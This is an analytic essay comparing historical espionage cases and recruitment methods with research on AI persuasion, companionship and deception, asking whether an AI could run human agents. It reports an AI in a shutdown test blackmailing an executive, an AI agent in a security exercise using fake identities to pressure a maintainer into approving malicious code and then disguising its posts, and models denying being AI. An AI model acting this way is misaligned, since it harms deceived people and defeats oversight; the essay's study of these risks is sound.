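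The pace of recruitment varied a good deal. Ames and Hanssen broke the law on the day they made contact, the two online handlers needed about a month, and Kuo took about seven years with Fondren. Two cases are too few to show that working online speeds up recruitment. The online handlers could also be blunt because they had little to lose from a refusal.

Recruits outnumber volunteers in the table only because it concentrates on cases with an active handler, which teach more about handling. Among 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990, Herbig found that 60 per cent volunteered and 40 per cent were recruited. A foreign service had approached 60 per cent of the recruits, and family or friends had approached the rest. She also found that 68 per cent of the whole group received no payment, whereas ten of the thirteen people in the table took money. Her group is broader,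 however, because about a fifth of it committed something other than classic espionage, and some of those people, such as leakers, needed no foreign handler.

### Three different failures

By the time officials made the clearance decision that mattered, Montes and Myers had already agreed to help Cuba, and Fondren already knew Lin. A better investigation could in principle have found these relationships, and Fondren's was the easiest to find.

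Ames, Hanssen, Nicholson, Bergersen and Schultz changed after officials had approved them, as did most of the spies in Project Slammer. Agencies can catch such people only by checking them again or by noticing what they do.

In other cases officials had the warning sign on file and accepted an innocent explanation for it. Ames's money and Montes's false statements are the best-known examples. DHRA, the Defense Department's human resources agency, lists the earlier case of Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer who sold the Soviet Union material on a widely used American cipher machine from 1963 to 1966. Investigators questioned him in 1964 about wealth he could not explain. He kept selling for two more years, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1981.

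Sometimes colleagues saw warning signs but didn't report them, so the signs never reached a file. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) draws on published accounts of Clyde Conrad, the Army sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary for more than $1 million. Conrad bragged about his wealth and invited at least four colleagues to join an illegal money-making scheme. None of them reported him. One told investigators he had assumed that Conrad "had something going", like almost everyone else in the Army at the time.

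That colleague's excuse is more plausible than it sounds. Many soldiers did have something going, and many CIA officers marry into wealthy families. Officials who explain away a warning sign are usually right, because most people who show it are loyal.

### The polygraph and Harold Nicholson

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. The examiner compares reactions to the questions that matter with reactions to control questions, which are meant to make even a truthful person slightly uneasy. The Intelligence Community Staff, reporting on Project Slammer, called the polygraph the "consistently most effective" security measure.

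The phrase doesn't specify what the polygraph was effective at. The surrounding remarks concern how spies regarded security, so it may mean that they feared the test more than anything else. Ames's dread of his 1986 test supports that reading. But the men in Slammer had all been caught, so the sample leaves out spies who passed a polygraph and are still undiscovered, as well as people who were deterred from spying by the prospect of a test.

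Nicholson's case is the strongest argument for the polygraph. He joined the CIA in 1980 and was its deputy chief in Kuala Lumpur from 1992 to 1994, where he was authorised to meet a Russian intelligence officer. The affidavit that the Department of Justice (1996) published on charging him describes routine polygraph tests on 16 and 20 October 1995. A computer review put the probability of deception at .97 on two questions, whether he was hiding involvement with a foreign intelligence service and whether he had had unauthorised contact with one. A third test on 4 December scored .88 on similar questions. Nicholson took deep breaths on the control questions, which would make his reactions to the others look smaller by comparison, until the examiner noticed and warned him.

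According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Thankless Task of Catching a Spy*, the FBI said that suspicion began with the October tests. Investigators then compared his travel with his bank accounts. They found that someone had wired $12,000 into his savings the day after his last authorised meeting with the Russian officer, in June 1994. He had also taken private trips to Asia about every six months, each followed by deposits that the FBI could not trace. In June 1996 agents in Singapore watched him put his camera bag in the boot of a Russian embassy car and then get into the car. The FBI arrested him that November, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

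John Deutch, the CIA's director, said Nicholson's arrest proved that the reforms made after Ames "work as designed". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the dates weaken his claim. Nicholson had been taking money for about 16 months before the first test. Two weeks after the third test he flew to Bangkok, and $26,900 of untraceable money followed. Until July 1996 he remained an instructor at the CIA's training centre, which gave him the biographical details and assignments of every new officer trained there. Investigators may have left him in place to gather evidence, but each month he stayed gave him more information to sell.

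Ames's charts had also shown reactions to questions about foreign contacts, but the CIA passed him on a retest in 1991. In Nicholson's case, officials took the result as a reason to look at bank records. The two outcomes differed mostly because of that follow-up, and a polygraph is of little use without it. Montes is a harder case for defenders of the test, because in 1994 she gave the examiner nothing to follow up. She had practised with the Cubans, but it is uncertain whether that is why she passed.

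Sullivan (2017), in *CIA and the Polygraph*, notes that intelligence agencies use the polygraph mainly to screen applicants, and that critics focus on the lack of scientific evidence for its validity. Even if the test works, screening at entry could catch someone like Montes, but someone like Ames or Nicholson would pass.

### How many innocent people a good test would flag

Nicholson's score of .97 described his charts, not the probability that he was a spy, which also depends on how many of the people tested are spies.

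*Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, puts the number of people eligible for classified information or a sensitive job at about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022, the latest total GAO gives. Suppose that 100 of them are spies, and that a test catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of loyal people. No polygraph has been shown to do this well in screening. The test would flag 90 spies and about 54,000 loyal people.

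The share of flagged people who are really spies is therefore

90 ÷ (90 + 53,999) ≈ 0.0017, or about 1 in 600.

Nobody knows the true number of spies, so the result is worth repeating for other guesses.

| Spies among 5.4 million | Spies flagged | Loyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged per spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 54,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 54,000 | 60 |

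ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) gives the official count for 2019 as 4.2 million people eligible for classified access. Using this narrower population would cut the number of false alarms by only about a fifth.

A second, unrelated piece of evidence helps much more, and so does testing a smaller group. If another check with the same accuracy were applied only to the people already flagged, about 540 loyal people and 81 spies would remain, or roughly seven loyal people for each spy. This holds only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A nervous person who fails one polygraph may well fail the next, but nervousness would not affect a check of their bank records. The team hunting for the source of the CIA's losses narrowed its search to a list of 198 employees with access to the lost cases. If one was a spy, the same test would wrongly flag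 about two of the rest, few enough to investigate properly.

### Continuous vetting

Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. Ames had an inquiry in 1983–84 and another in 1991, after he had been spying for about six years. Continuous vetting replaces these reinvestigations with automated checks of public, government and agency records. A record such as an arrest generates an alert, and a person then has to look into it.

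David Cattler, then director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), told reporters in December 2024 that the agency had enrolled about four million clearance holders in continuous vetting (Defense One, 2025). The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform, confirms that everyone in a national security position is now enrolled. The government plans to finish enrolling people in other positions in September 2028. Agencies' requests for old-style reinvestigations fell from 7,716 in one quarter of 2025 to 337 three quarters later, and ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA has since ended such requests. In February 2026, DCSA (2026) began extending Rap Back to contractors generally. This service tells an agency when someone whose fingerprints are on file has been arrested.

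The council says that DCSA now identifies problem behaviour in high-risk jobs an average of three years earlier. That figure is DCSA's own estimate and covers every kind of problem. The council also reports about 1.13 new alerts needing action per hundred people each quarter. Among four million people, that would be about 45,000 alerts a quarter, very few of which can concern espionage.

Staff have struggled to keep up with alerts. The number awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)*. ExecutiveGov reports that some people who generate alerts are also hard to reach.

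Of the thirteen people in the table, Ames is the one continuous vetting would most likely have flagged, because the Treasury already held reports of his large cash transactions. But the alert would have gone to the same small office that let its inquiry into his money lapse.

Nicholson's case is less clear. On December 31, 1994, he took $13,000 in hundred-dollar bills to his credit union in Oregon, more than the $10,000 above which American banks must report cash transactions. Later he was more careful, and the largest deposit the FBI listed after his December 1995 trip was $4,400.

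The system would probably have missed most of the others. Montes had no unexplained money, Bergersen avoided depositing his in a bank, and Kuo paid Fondren too little to stand out. Love affairs and online friendships don't appear in a credit file. Schultz's payments might have shown up, depending on how he received them, but an extra $42,000 over 16 months could look like income from a second job.

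Records of what people read at work are a different source of evidence. A CIA audit in July 1996 found that Nicholson had searched databases for "Russia" and "Chechnya". A similar audit might have caught Myers, who looked at reports on Cuba, but not Montes, who searched only for things her job could explain.

### What handlers asked for

The Chechnya searches also show how a foreign service's question can reach an agency through a recruited employee. In March 1996 a Russian liaison officer asked the FBI for information about Chechen terrorism, and mentioned that headquarters had sent the same request to its officers worldwide. Six weeks later, in April, Nicholson asked CIA colleagues for background on Chechnya. He said he needed it for a training exercise, but officials at the training centre said they had planned no such exercise. By July he had moved to the Counterterrorism Center, where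 he could have had a legitimate reason to search, so his April questions are the stronger evidence.

Handlers in these cases almost always asked for information. The KGB sent Hanssen lists of questions, Kuo wanted sales figures, and Wei's officer wanted manuals and blueprints. When handlers asked for an action, it was to get information or to hide that they were collecting it. Shriver's officers paid him to apply for government jobs, and Schultz's client told him to buy a new phone. Camp describes how Conrad tested Roderick Ramsay, a younger soldier, by having him photograph people and carry money between countries before asking him to steal documents.

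No handler in the table is known to have asked an agent to damage equipment, disable a system or use a weapon. The closest case is the accusation that Marine guards let KGB officers into the Moscow embassy, but that accusation collapsed. One likely reason is that sabotage gets noticed, and the service would then lose an agent who could have kept copying papers. These were also peacetime cases, and a service preparing for war might ask for something else. A database of espionage cases would probably miss saboteurs.

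### Christopher Cooke and the weapons crews

Cooke, a second lieutenant, was deputy commander of a Titan nuclear missile crew in Kansas. In late 1980 he began telephoning and visiting the Soviet embassy to offer classified information. The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* reported that he visited three times and gave the Soviets information so sensitive that Titan targets and codes had to be changed. DHRA says his motives were never fully determined. He had sought a job at the CIA at least twice, and reportedly wanted to establish his credentials with the Soviets for academic research.

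The US Court of Military Appeals' *Cooke v. Orser* describes what happened next. In late April 1981 Air Force investigators told Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, of their suspicions. They advised against letting Cooke go on leave, but the command let him go and had him watched. Agents detained him on 5 May and questioned him for about four days without telling him of his rights, assuring him that they wanted to assess the damage, not prosecute. His first written statement, 17 pages long, largely cleared him. A senior counterintelligence official thought it might be true because "spies just don't walk in the front door of the Soviet Embassy", although Ames did so four years later.

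The command's chief lawyer then told Cooke's counsel that Cooke would not be prosecuted if he disclosed everything and passed a polygraph. Cooke disclosed much more. Air Force examiners judged he had passed, but the command said he had not and charged him. The court ordered the charges dismissed in February 1982, by two votes to one according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Officer facing spy charge is ruled to have immunity* (1982), and Cooke resigned his commission.

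His case shows that an officer trusted with nuclear missiles could take secrets to an adversary that had not sought him out. DHRA lists three other servicemen who worked near nuclear or undersea weapons and approached the Soviets in 1981 and 1982. Brian Horton, who worked in a nuclear strike planning office, wrote once and telephoned four times to offer the American nuclear war plan. Michael Murphy, a sailor on the submarine USS James K. Polk, called the Soviet mission to the United Nations to propose a deal. Brian Slavens, a Marine who guarded an undersea weapons site in Alaska, deserted his post and went into the Soviet embassy hoping to make $500 to $1,000. During his visit, which lasted less than half an hour, the Soviets had him write a short account of his life and asked him to reconsider.

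These four cases don't show how common such approaches were, because no one has published how many people served in comparable posts. All four men offered information, and nothing public indicates that the Soviets asked any of them to interfere with a weapon. None had a handler for long, if at all. Cooke's case doesn't show whether a patient handler could have persuaded a missile officer to do something with his missile rather than talk about it.

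## What AI systems have been shown to do that handlers do

As far as is known, every handler in the historical cases was human. Evidence about AI systems comes from experiments, most of them on paid volunteers, and from a few incidents involving people who had not agreed to take part. None of the experiments used classified information or asked anyone to commit a crime. Each experiment covers one part of a handler's job, such as changing someone's mind, keeping up a relationship, gaining a hold over a person or approaching people under a false name.

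### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers came from three universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

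The table gives the shift in opinion beyond the control group's, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
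| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by about four. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of people.

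The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. How far opinions moved correlated closely with the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, which was about 37 for the AI at full speed and 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing them.

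That last finding would interest anyone planning a false-flag recruitment. But the AI's lead came from sending a lot of information quickly, which few of the known handlers did. Kuo cultivated Bergersen over dinners and trips, and the KGB's letters to Hanssen were mostly thanks and questions. Receiving many facts in a short time may change a person's view of a policy without making him more willing to copy a document.

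### How far a donation is from a crime

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus, talked for about ten minutes with either an AI or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group's. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by about 21 pence.

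The participants were giving away money they had received that day, to a cause few people object to. They risked nothing, had nothing to hide, and faced no second request. A cleared employee who agrees to help a foreign service risks his career and freedom, and has to keep deceiving colleagues afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say the result may differ where more is at risk.

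A small average effect does not rule out recruitment either. Dickson Yeo's fake consulting company received more than 400 résumés, and a recruiter with that many replies needs only one or two people to agree. An experiment that measures average gifts cannot show how many people would agree.

Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for leading them through small commitments towards a larger one, the method Burkett recommends to case officers. These ratings are weak evidence that the AI used this method more, because participants rated it higher on every tactic the researchers asked about, perhaps only because it had convinced them.

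The effects had faded when the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave. Handlers, however, talk to their agents repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The human persuaders were also all strangers to the participants, so the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the target already trusts, as Montes trusted Velazquez.

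### Talking to a machine for weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated the experience on 100-point scales.

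| What participants rated | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness when a conversation ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose by about 1.9 points a week for all versions |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell by about 1.7 points a week for all versions |
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
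| How helpful the AI was | No real difference | Little change |

Burkett wants an agent to look forward to meetings because the officer seems to understand him, but the participants in this trial grew sadder at parting from the AI while feeling less understood. A moderately warm model produced the most attachment, and the warmest one put people off. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once.

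The researchers also gave some versions of the model a memory of earlier chats. Participants noticed, but the memory had little effect on attachment. People often believed that a warm model remembered them when it had no record of earlier chats.

The trial's findings on disclosure matter most for the assessing stage of recruitment, when an officer learns about a target's troubles. On average, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100. Warmth added only 2.5 points, so participants were nearly as comfortable with the coldest versions of the AI as with the friendly ones. Those assigned to emotional topics were about seven points more comfortable disclosing things than those who discussed politics, and about nine points more reliant on the AI. Yeo's handlers had wanted him to learn whether a person was unhappy at work or short of money, which people evidently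 find easy to discuss with an AI. However, the participants knew they were in a supervised study, and they were rating their comfort with sharing personal information, not state secrets.

Four weeks with a warm AI had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. But 23 per cent of the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. An estimated one additional person would fall into that pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

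### Loneliness and dependence

Wei told his judge that loneliness had clouded his judgement, so it would matter if chatbots made people lonelier. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and saw less of other people, even after the researchers accounted for how each person had scored at the start.

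The participants decided how long to talk, however, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of the season or anything else that happened that month. People who discussed personal subjects were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics made people more reliant.

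In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

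Both trials lasted a month or less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Continued companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the paper links to less contact with other people. This was a survey, not an experiment, so an unhappy year may have led some users to the chatbot rather than resulted from using it.

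Some companion apps already try to keep users from leaving a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six large companion apps, five of which answered a user's goodbye with emotional pressure such as guilt, which made people stay longer. Handlers also have to respond when someone wants to leave, and Delisle's handler responded with a threat. However, extending a chat is much easier than keeping an agent who has decided to stop spying.

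None of these trials deliberately chose people in a crisis, which is when Charney and Wilder think spies are most open to an approach. Averages across healthy volunteers could miss a strong effect on a few isolated people.

### A friend who was secretly an AI

The people in those trials knew they were talking to a machine, but an AI handler would probably pretend to be human. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of deception in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance-baiting, in which scammers build a friendship or romance by text before steering the victim into a fake investment.

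In one study, researchers told 22 volunteers that they would get to know two strangers over WhatsApp for seven days. For each volunteer, one stranger was a university employee with six hours' training and the other was an AI. Both followed a plan modelled on real scammers' methods, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46 per cent) and the human partners persuaded four (18 per cent).

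The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy overall and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Some suspected it was an AI but accepted its denials. One wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Twenty of the 22 correctly picked out the AI, but only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI.

Installing an app resembles both the small first favour that Burkett advises officers to ask for and the translation work Velazquez offered Montes, and it leaves open the same question about what comes next. The experiment was tiny, and another ten people had enrolled and dropped out. The volunteers were told to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so neither partner had to win their attention. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which may explain part of the gap. The employees were chatting as part of their ordinary duties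 and may have put less effort into it than scammers or intelligence officers, who have far more practice and far more to gain.

The researchers also tested whether the makers' safeguards would expose the pretence. They instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then asked them directly whether they were AI. The models denied it or stayed in character every time. Automatic filters for harmful messages did not help either, because the conversations were friendly and contained nothing objectionable.

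### An affair in the company email

In the known cases, handlers mostly used persuasion and friendship, but some used compromising information to pressure people. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a test in which Claude did the same. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the description.

Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI system down at 5 p.m. that day. It then wrote to him, threatening to tell his wife and his superiors about the affair. Anthropic says that models from several developers behaved harmfully in such tests, and takes this as a sign of a general risk rather than a fault in one company's training. It calls the behaviour "agentic misalignment" and compares the model to a trusted employee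 who turns against the employer.

The model found a damaging secret, linked it to the person who could give the model what the situation called for, and made a threat, all steps that a handler would recognise. It had the kind of access that a company might give an AI assistant for ordinary work, whereas a foreign officer would have had to steal a target's private correspondence.

However, Anthropic wrote the emails and put the secret, the man who held it and a reason to use it in one small mailbox, with a deadline that forced a quick choice. A real mailbox would contain thousands of irrelevant messages, and the model could ask several people for help. The test does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, or whether the model believed the company was real.

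No real person received the threat, so the test does not show whether such a threat works. The test ended once the threat was sent, which is the point where Roy Rhodes's usefulness began to decline. A real executive might have reported the message to his security department, and his employer could have switched the model off. The model's aim was also simpler than a handler's, because it sought to prevent one decision that afternoon, while a handler needs an agent to deliver documents for years. Anthropic speculated about longer schemes against people who posed no immediate threat. At the time it knew of no case of such behaviour by an AI model in real use.

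### Fake identities on the open internet

A year later, AI systems did deceive real people outside a fictional setting. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber security exercise in which the institute asked seven models to break into a simulated network. AISI calls the systems "agents", meaning software that works through many steps without help, a sense unrelated to espionage.

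AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the models internet access to measure their full ability. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. Ten of the 122 runs had included actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

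In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the system edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The system also contacted other people directly. One was suspicious of the files and opened them in an isolated environment where they could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm.

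Without being told to deceive anyone, the system tried to reach its goal through a stranger who had the power to approve something. This is closer to spotting and approaching a target than anything in the experiments, and the people involved had not volunteered. In another run, a system left messages and accounts that later systems found and used, a crude version of a handler passing a case to a colleague.

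It is unclear how much the incident shows about ordinary use. AISI had not instructed the systems to stay off the open internet or to leave people alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the system to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution, though similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single system, so they are not 19 independent examples. AISI found mixed evidence on whether and when the system recognised that it was dealing with real people.

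The attempt was also poor handling compared with the human cases. It lasted at most a few days, offered the maintainer nothing, and aimed at a single approval. He was used to judging code from strangers and lost nothing by refusing, whereas a handler usually looks for someone with a reason to agree.

### Looking for a real case

There appears to be no public case in which an AI system recruited a person with a security clearance or ran an agent. The closest documented case is a recruitment scheme that used AI as a tool. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies aimed at current and former clearance holders. The operators, who began in November 2023, advertised vague analyst jobs, paid well for reports, and pressed applicants for "insider" information, much as Schultz's client and Yeo had.

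The operators used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs of people who did not exist. Roman Rozhavsky, who leads the FBI's counterintelligence division, blamed Chinese intelligence services and said they were using AI-generated content to trick, recruit or coerce Americans. The operators have denied that any foreign government was involved, and seizing websites does not test the claim as a trial would. In its account, the department does not say that an AI held the conversations with applicants.

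According to Citizen Portal, which publishes summaries of public meetings, an FBI official, probably Rozhavsky, said that intelligence officers can use AI to automate conversations. He said this removes the awkward language that used to give them away. The summary gives no example and appears to misspell his name, so it is weak evidence of what recruiters do.

Better evidence of AI in daily use comes from criminals. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies based on the chat so far. About 87 per cent of the staff in these operations did the early work of finding victims and building trust. Nobody reported that an AI did all of the trust-building,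 and insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper. The gangs gave the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, to their most experienced people. An intelligence service might likewise leave the recruitment pitch to its most experienced officers.

Public discussion among intelligence professionals mostly concerns the future. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Washington policy group SCSP, proposes that AI hold hundreds of early conversations with targets at once. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article the CIA published, predicts that human sources will matter more. The CIA's announced plans concern analysis. Lawfare reports that Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expects AI "co-workers" to help draft and edit its judgments within a couple of years.

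The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. Ames and Montes each spied for years before they were caught, and investigators may not be able to tell from an agent's messages whether a person or a machine wrote the handler's side. Schultz's client, whom prosecutors have never publicly identified, first wrote to him in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An agent whom an AI recruited in 2023 would have been spying for about three years by now.

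## What the cases imply if the handler were an AI

There is no known case of an AI running a human agent, so any forecast has to combine the old cases with the recent experiments. The argument that an AI could act as a handler has four premises.

1. Many agents begin with a need or grievance of their own.
2. A handler's main contribution is to keep them spying.
3. Handlers have managed this in writing.
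4. An AI system can keep up such writing with many people at once.

Each of the four holds for some of the cases and fails for others. If all four held in every case, a foreign service could leave most of its handling to software.

### Agents who began on their own

Ames and Hanssen had decided to sell secrets before any KGB officer tried to recruit them. Herbig's figures suggest that they were typical, since a foreign service initiated contact with only about a quarter of her 67 offenders. Montes was recruited, but she was already angry about US policy in Nicaragua when Velazquez invited her to dinner.

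Fondren doesn't fit the premise well because he had a small consulting business and no known grievance, and Kuo led him towards secrets over several years. Schultz wanted money but had no known crisis when a client offered him $200 for an essay. In cases like these the recruiter creates the opportunity, and an AI could do that through messages.

Volunteers also choose whom to approach. Ames went to the Soviet Embassy because he knew Moscow wanted what he had and could pay for it. A service that used AI would still attract such people, but an AI acting alone has no embassy they could go to. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, proposes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that an "AI officer" handle the first contact with walk-ins. He writes that most walk-ins are fabricators, dangles or disturbed people, and that each one exposes a human officer to risk.

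### What kept them spying

There is good evidence that handlers keep agents spying. Ames meant to sell secrets once but continued for almost nine years. Montes lost her original cause in 1990 and found another while her handlers supported her. Rhodes stopped spying once nobody could reach him.

Different things kept each spy cooperating, however, and many of them went beyond talk. Ames said that a promise of $2 million had sealed his cooperation. Hanssen received compliments and cash in the same package. Montes regularly spent time with people who knew her secret.

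Besides keeping willing spies going, handlers got sources to deliver more valuable material. Kuo moved a retired officer from writing opinion papers to delivering classified text, and Schultz's client taught him which documents were worth more. An AI handler would have to do the same. In the closest experiment, the AI only had to get volunteers to install a harmless app.

### Handling by letter

Hanssen's case is the strongest evidence that a handler can work entirely in writing, since the KGB ran him for six years without seeing him. Schultz and Wei are two more recent examples. All three men were paid, so their cases don't show how well written contact would work without money.

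Hanssen was also unusually easy to handle from a distance because he knew how services lose their agents, designed his own codes and refused procedures he thought unsafe. Most agents would need more guidance. Wei, an amateur, got such guidance in messages, but his handler still needed photographs of handwritten receipts, and his correspondence helped to convict him.

### Many conversations at once

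This premise concerns AI alone, so only the experiments can test it. In them, AI systems out-argued skilled people for a quarter of an hour and held people's interest for up to four weeks. No experiment has lasted as long as even the shorter spy cases.

Averages may also hide a few people who are much easier to influence. A study described in Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that RAND found 49 documented cases of people who lost contact with reality after long exchanges with chatbots. About half had earlier mental health conditions. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports that RAND thinks such cases are unlikely to affect key national security jobs in the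 near term, and worries more about someone deliberately using AI to manipulate chosen people. A recruiter who can write to thousands of people could look for the rare one who responds.

But writing to more people also makes it likelier that somebody reports the approach. Suppose that each person contacted has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each person contacted:

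- 10 people: about 90 per cent
- 100 people: about 37 per cent
- 300 people: about 5 per cent

The 1 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has published a real rate. A report exposes the other conversations only if investigators can link them, which separate false identities would make harder. Still, a system with hundreds of contacts faces this problem far more than a human handler with three agents.

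### What SCSP and Mulligan expect

SCSP published *The Digital Case Officer* in September 2025, after workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from AI companies. It urges American agencies to build AI case officers. It opens with a story, written by a language model and set in 2028, in which an AI picks out a discontented researcher at a foreign ministry and exchanges messages with them for about a week. When the researcher offers a secure means of contact, a human officer takes over and arranges a meeting.

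The handover reflects SCSP's main reservation, which is that "an algorithm cannot perform" the process of building the trust that leads someone to betray a country. But SCSP also expects that targets may come to see the AI as a particularly understanding friend, and notes that sources often commit because of emotional bonds. These claims are hard to reconcile with the reservation. A source's trust depends on what the source believes about the handler, and the volunteers in Gressel's study rated an AI more trustworthy than a person before they learned which was which.

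SCSP makes a better case about what happens later. An agent who discovers that he risked his life on the word of a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. An agent in danger may also need direct contact with a person, and SCSP doubts that encrypted apps can replace it.

SCSP would require an accountable officer to approve every recruitment and every risky task. This requirement would make clear who is responsible if an agent is caught and executed, but it does not show that an AI would fail without the officer. A less scrupulous service could skip the approval.

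Mulligan, who served in Latin America, gives three reasons why human intelligence will become more valuable. The first is that AI will make satellite images and other technical collection cheap for everyone, so a state will gain its advantage from sources that rivals cannot easily copy. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models once made a few gamblers rich. Now that every serious bettor has them, the extra profit comes from judgement again.

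His second reason is that a government could generate ten false telephone calls for every real one, and an agent inside that government could tell an eavesdropping service which were real. His third is that dead drops and brief meetings will become more useful if AI makes electronic messages easy to forge or intercept. A shorter version of the argument, published in The Cipher Brief, is a reply to the columnist David Ignatius, who had written that human spies in the field would become rare.

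The points about scarcity and fakery concern the value of human agents, not who or what should handle them. If agents become more valuable, services will have more reason to look for them by every available means, including AI. Mulligan writes that the best models already rival people at persuasion in some limited settings, and he wants case officers to use them to prepare for meetings.

His argument about trust applies more directly to an AI handler. He imagines a listener, Diane, who hears a message about some claim. Part of the message depends on whether the claim is true and the rest is pure persuasion, but she can't tell the two apart. As machines get better at persuasion, she should let remote messages change her mind less and rely more on people she meets.

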